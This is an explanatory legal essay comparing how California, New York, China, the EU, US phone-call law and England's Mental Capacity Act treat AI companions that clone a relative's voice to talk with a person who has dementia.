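California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the California law covers AI systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. An agent that imitates a relative and answers a mother every day fits this description well.

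The company must clearly tell an adult user that the chatbot is artificial if a *reasonable person* would otherwise think it human. A convincing clone of the user's daughter meets that condition. But a crude clone might fool a woman with dementia without fooling a reasonable person, and then the company would not have to tell her it is artificial.

If the company knows that the user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, even if this is obvious. At least every three hours of continuing use, it must also remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't ban chatbots that imitate a child's parent.

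New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025 and has no reasonable-person test. It covers AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask about emotions without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The company must tell every user at the start that they aren't communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. But it doesn't have to give the opening notice more than once a day, so a woman who calls her daughter's cloned voice 30 times a day may hear that notice only on the first call.

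If KindredMind serves recipients in New York and its agent meets the definition of a companion, the company must give the notice even if a caregiver wants to keep quiet about the AI. The person talking to the agent is its user in the ordinary sense, even if someone else pays.

Enforcement also differs between the two states. According to Xin, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but they must show that the violation injured them. A mother who never discovers the clone is unlikely to sue, and the relative who could sue for her may be the one who set up the clone.

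Xin argues that American law treats users as rational people who can manage a relationship with AI once they know what it is, while Chinese law treats them as vulnerable people within a network of social relationships. Dementia is a strong counterexample to the American assumption. But Xin mainly analysed China's December draft, and the final Measures dropped the ban on imitating older users' relatives, which was the clearest example of the contrast.

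### Consent before the phone rings

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 protects people from some calls by these companions because it restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, soon after voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the term includes voices made with AI. A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling them with such a voice, except in an emergency or where another exemption applies.

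This matters to families who follow Thomas's advice and have the agent call in the early evening. A donor who lets the company use her voice has not consented to the call on her mother's behalf. If the mother cannot consent, the company should ask permission from someone with legal authority to act for her. The Act expressly covers calls to patients' rooms in hospitals and homes for the elderly, as well as to mobile phones.

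A person who receives an illegal call need not prove further harm to sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately. At $500 a call, a year of daily calls could cost a company $182,500. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act, so a judge could disagree with the 2024 ruling, although a cloned voice is an artificial voice in the ordinary meaning of the words.

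The consent rule probably doesn't cover an agent that only answers calls. The Act restricts making or initiating calls, and a mother who rings the agent makes the call herself. Further FCC proposals in August 2024 also concerned outgoing AI calls and left out software that answers incoming ones. An agent may therefore need the mother's consent to ring her but not to answer when she rings, even if it uses the same voice and deceives her in the same way.

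Artificial-voice messages must also begin by identifying the person or business responsible for the call. This is weak protection against a clone. If Anna arranged the call, "Hi Mum, it's Anna" might satisfy the rule without revealing that Anna isn't speaking.

### Who decides for someone who cannot

England has no equivalent of these AI disclosure laws, but its Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how other people may make decisions for an adult who lacks capacity. The Act presumes that adults can decide for themselves. If Anna's mother can understand and weigh an explanation of the calls, with help if necessary, the choice is hers, even if Anna thinks it unwise. Anna can't use the Act to justify deceiving her mother for her own good.

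If her mother can't make this decision, Anna doesn't have authority to make it just because she is next of kin. If her mother signed a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare while she had capacity, the person she named can now make such decisions. An attorney for money and property could pay the company's bills but would have no authority over her care. The Court of Protection can also decide, or appoint a deputy to do so. For everyday care, the Act protects carers from some legal claims if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that they are acting in the person's best interests.

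Whoever decides what is in her best interests must help her take part as far as possible, and consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values, not only what keeps her calm. Where practical, they must also consult her other carers and people interested in her welfare. If she once wrote that no machine should pretend to be her daughter, they must take that seriously, but it would not bind them, because a binding advance refusal under the Act covers only medical treatment.

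Anna's need for sleep counts if exhaustion would make the care she gives her mother worse, or if her mother would have wanted to spare her that exhaustion. Convenience for Anna isn't enough to justify using the clone. She must also consider whether something that restricts her mother's rights and freedom less would work as well. An openly artificial helper is an obvious candidate, so she should normally try one first.

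The Act doesn't specifically forbid deception. English courts have accepted that staff may hide medicine in a patient's food if she needs the medicine and lacks the capacity to refuse it. They expect staff to consult others, write down the plan and review it regularly. An undisclosed clone might be lawful on similar grounds if a woman is terrified every evening, honest alternatives have failed and the clone clearly helps her. The comparison is limited because the benefits of a necessary medicine are usually much better established than a clone's. No English court appears to have ruled on a cloned relative.

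Even a sound decision would not cover every use of the clone. The recipient's best interests might justify a reassuring call at night, but not a false promise of a visit or a daytime call that lets Anna stop visiting. A company cannot make the decision once for all its customers, because the decision depends on each recipient's wishes, condition and alternatives. In practice, a daughter may decide alone, and nobody will check unless a brother, nurse or social worker objects.

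### What remains after the notice is forgotten

Suppose a woman with dementia rings an agent 30 times a day, for two minutes a call. The EU's rule could entitle her to a single notice, on her first call, that she is talking to an AI. In New York she would get one a day. California requires a notice for adults but sets no interval for repeating it. China requires providers to take effective measures to notify users, and to remind them after every two hours of continuous use, which her two-minute calls would never reach. If she forgets each notice within minutes, only the rules that bind other people can protect her.

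| Rules | Who is protected | What they must be told | What is forbidden | What someone who forgets the notice gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's final Measures | All users, with special rules for minors and the elderly | That it is an AI, with reminders after two hours of continuous use | Virtual relatives for minors, and encouraging dependence that damages real relationships | A child is still protected by the ban. An older person has help in emergencies, but no ban on clones. |
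| EU AI Act | Anyone who talks to an AI | That it is an AI, by the first interaction, and that a deepfake is artificial | Exploiting age or disability in a way likely to cause significant harm | Protection from serious harm, but not from the mistaken belief itself |
| California | Users of companion chatbots, especially minors | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person would be misled. Minors get reminders every three hours. | Sexually explicit images for minors, but not clones of relatives | Very little |
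| New York | All users of AI companions | That it isn't human, up to once a day at the start and every three hours in a continuing conversation | Running a companion without a procedure for suicidal users, but not clones of relatives | A new notice each day, which she may forget again |
| US phone-call law | The person called | Who is responsible for the call | Most artificial-voice calls without prior consent | A requirement of consent when the agent rings her, but probably not when she rings it |
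| England's Mental Capacity Act | Adults who cannot make the decision themselves | Whatever helps them take part in it | Making the decision without regard to their best interests | Duties on her carers that don't depend on her memory |
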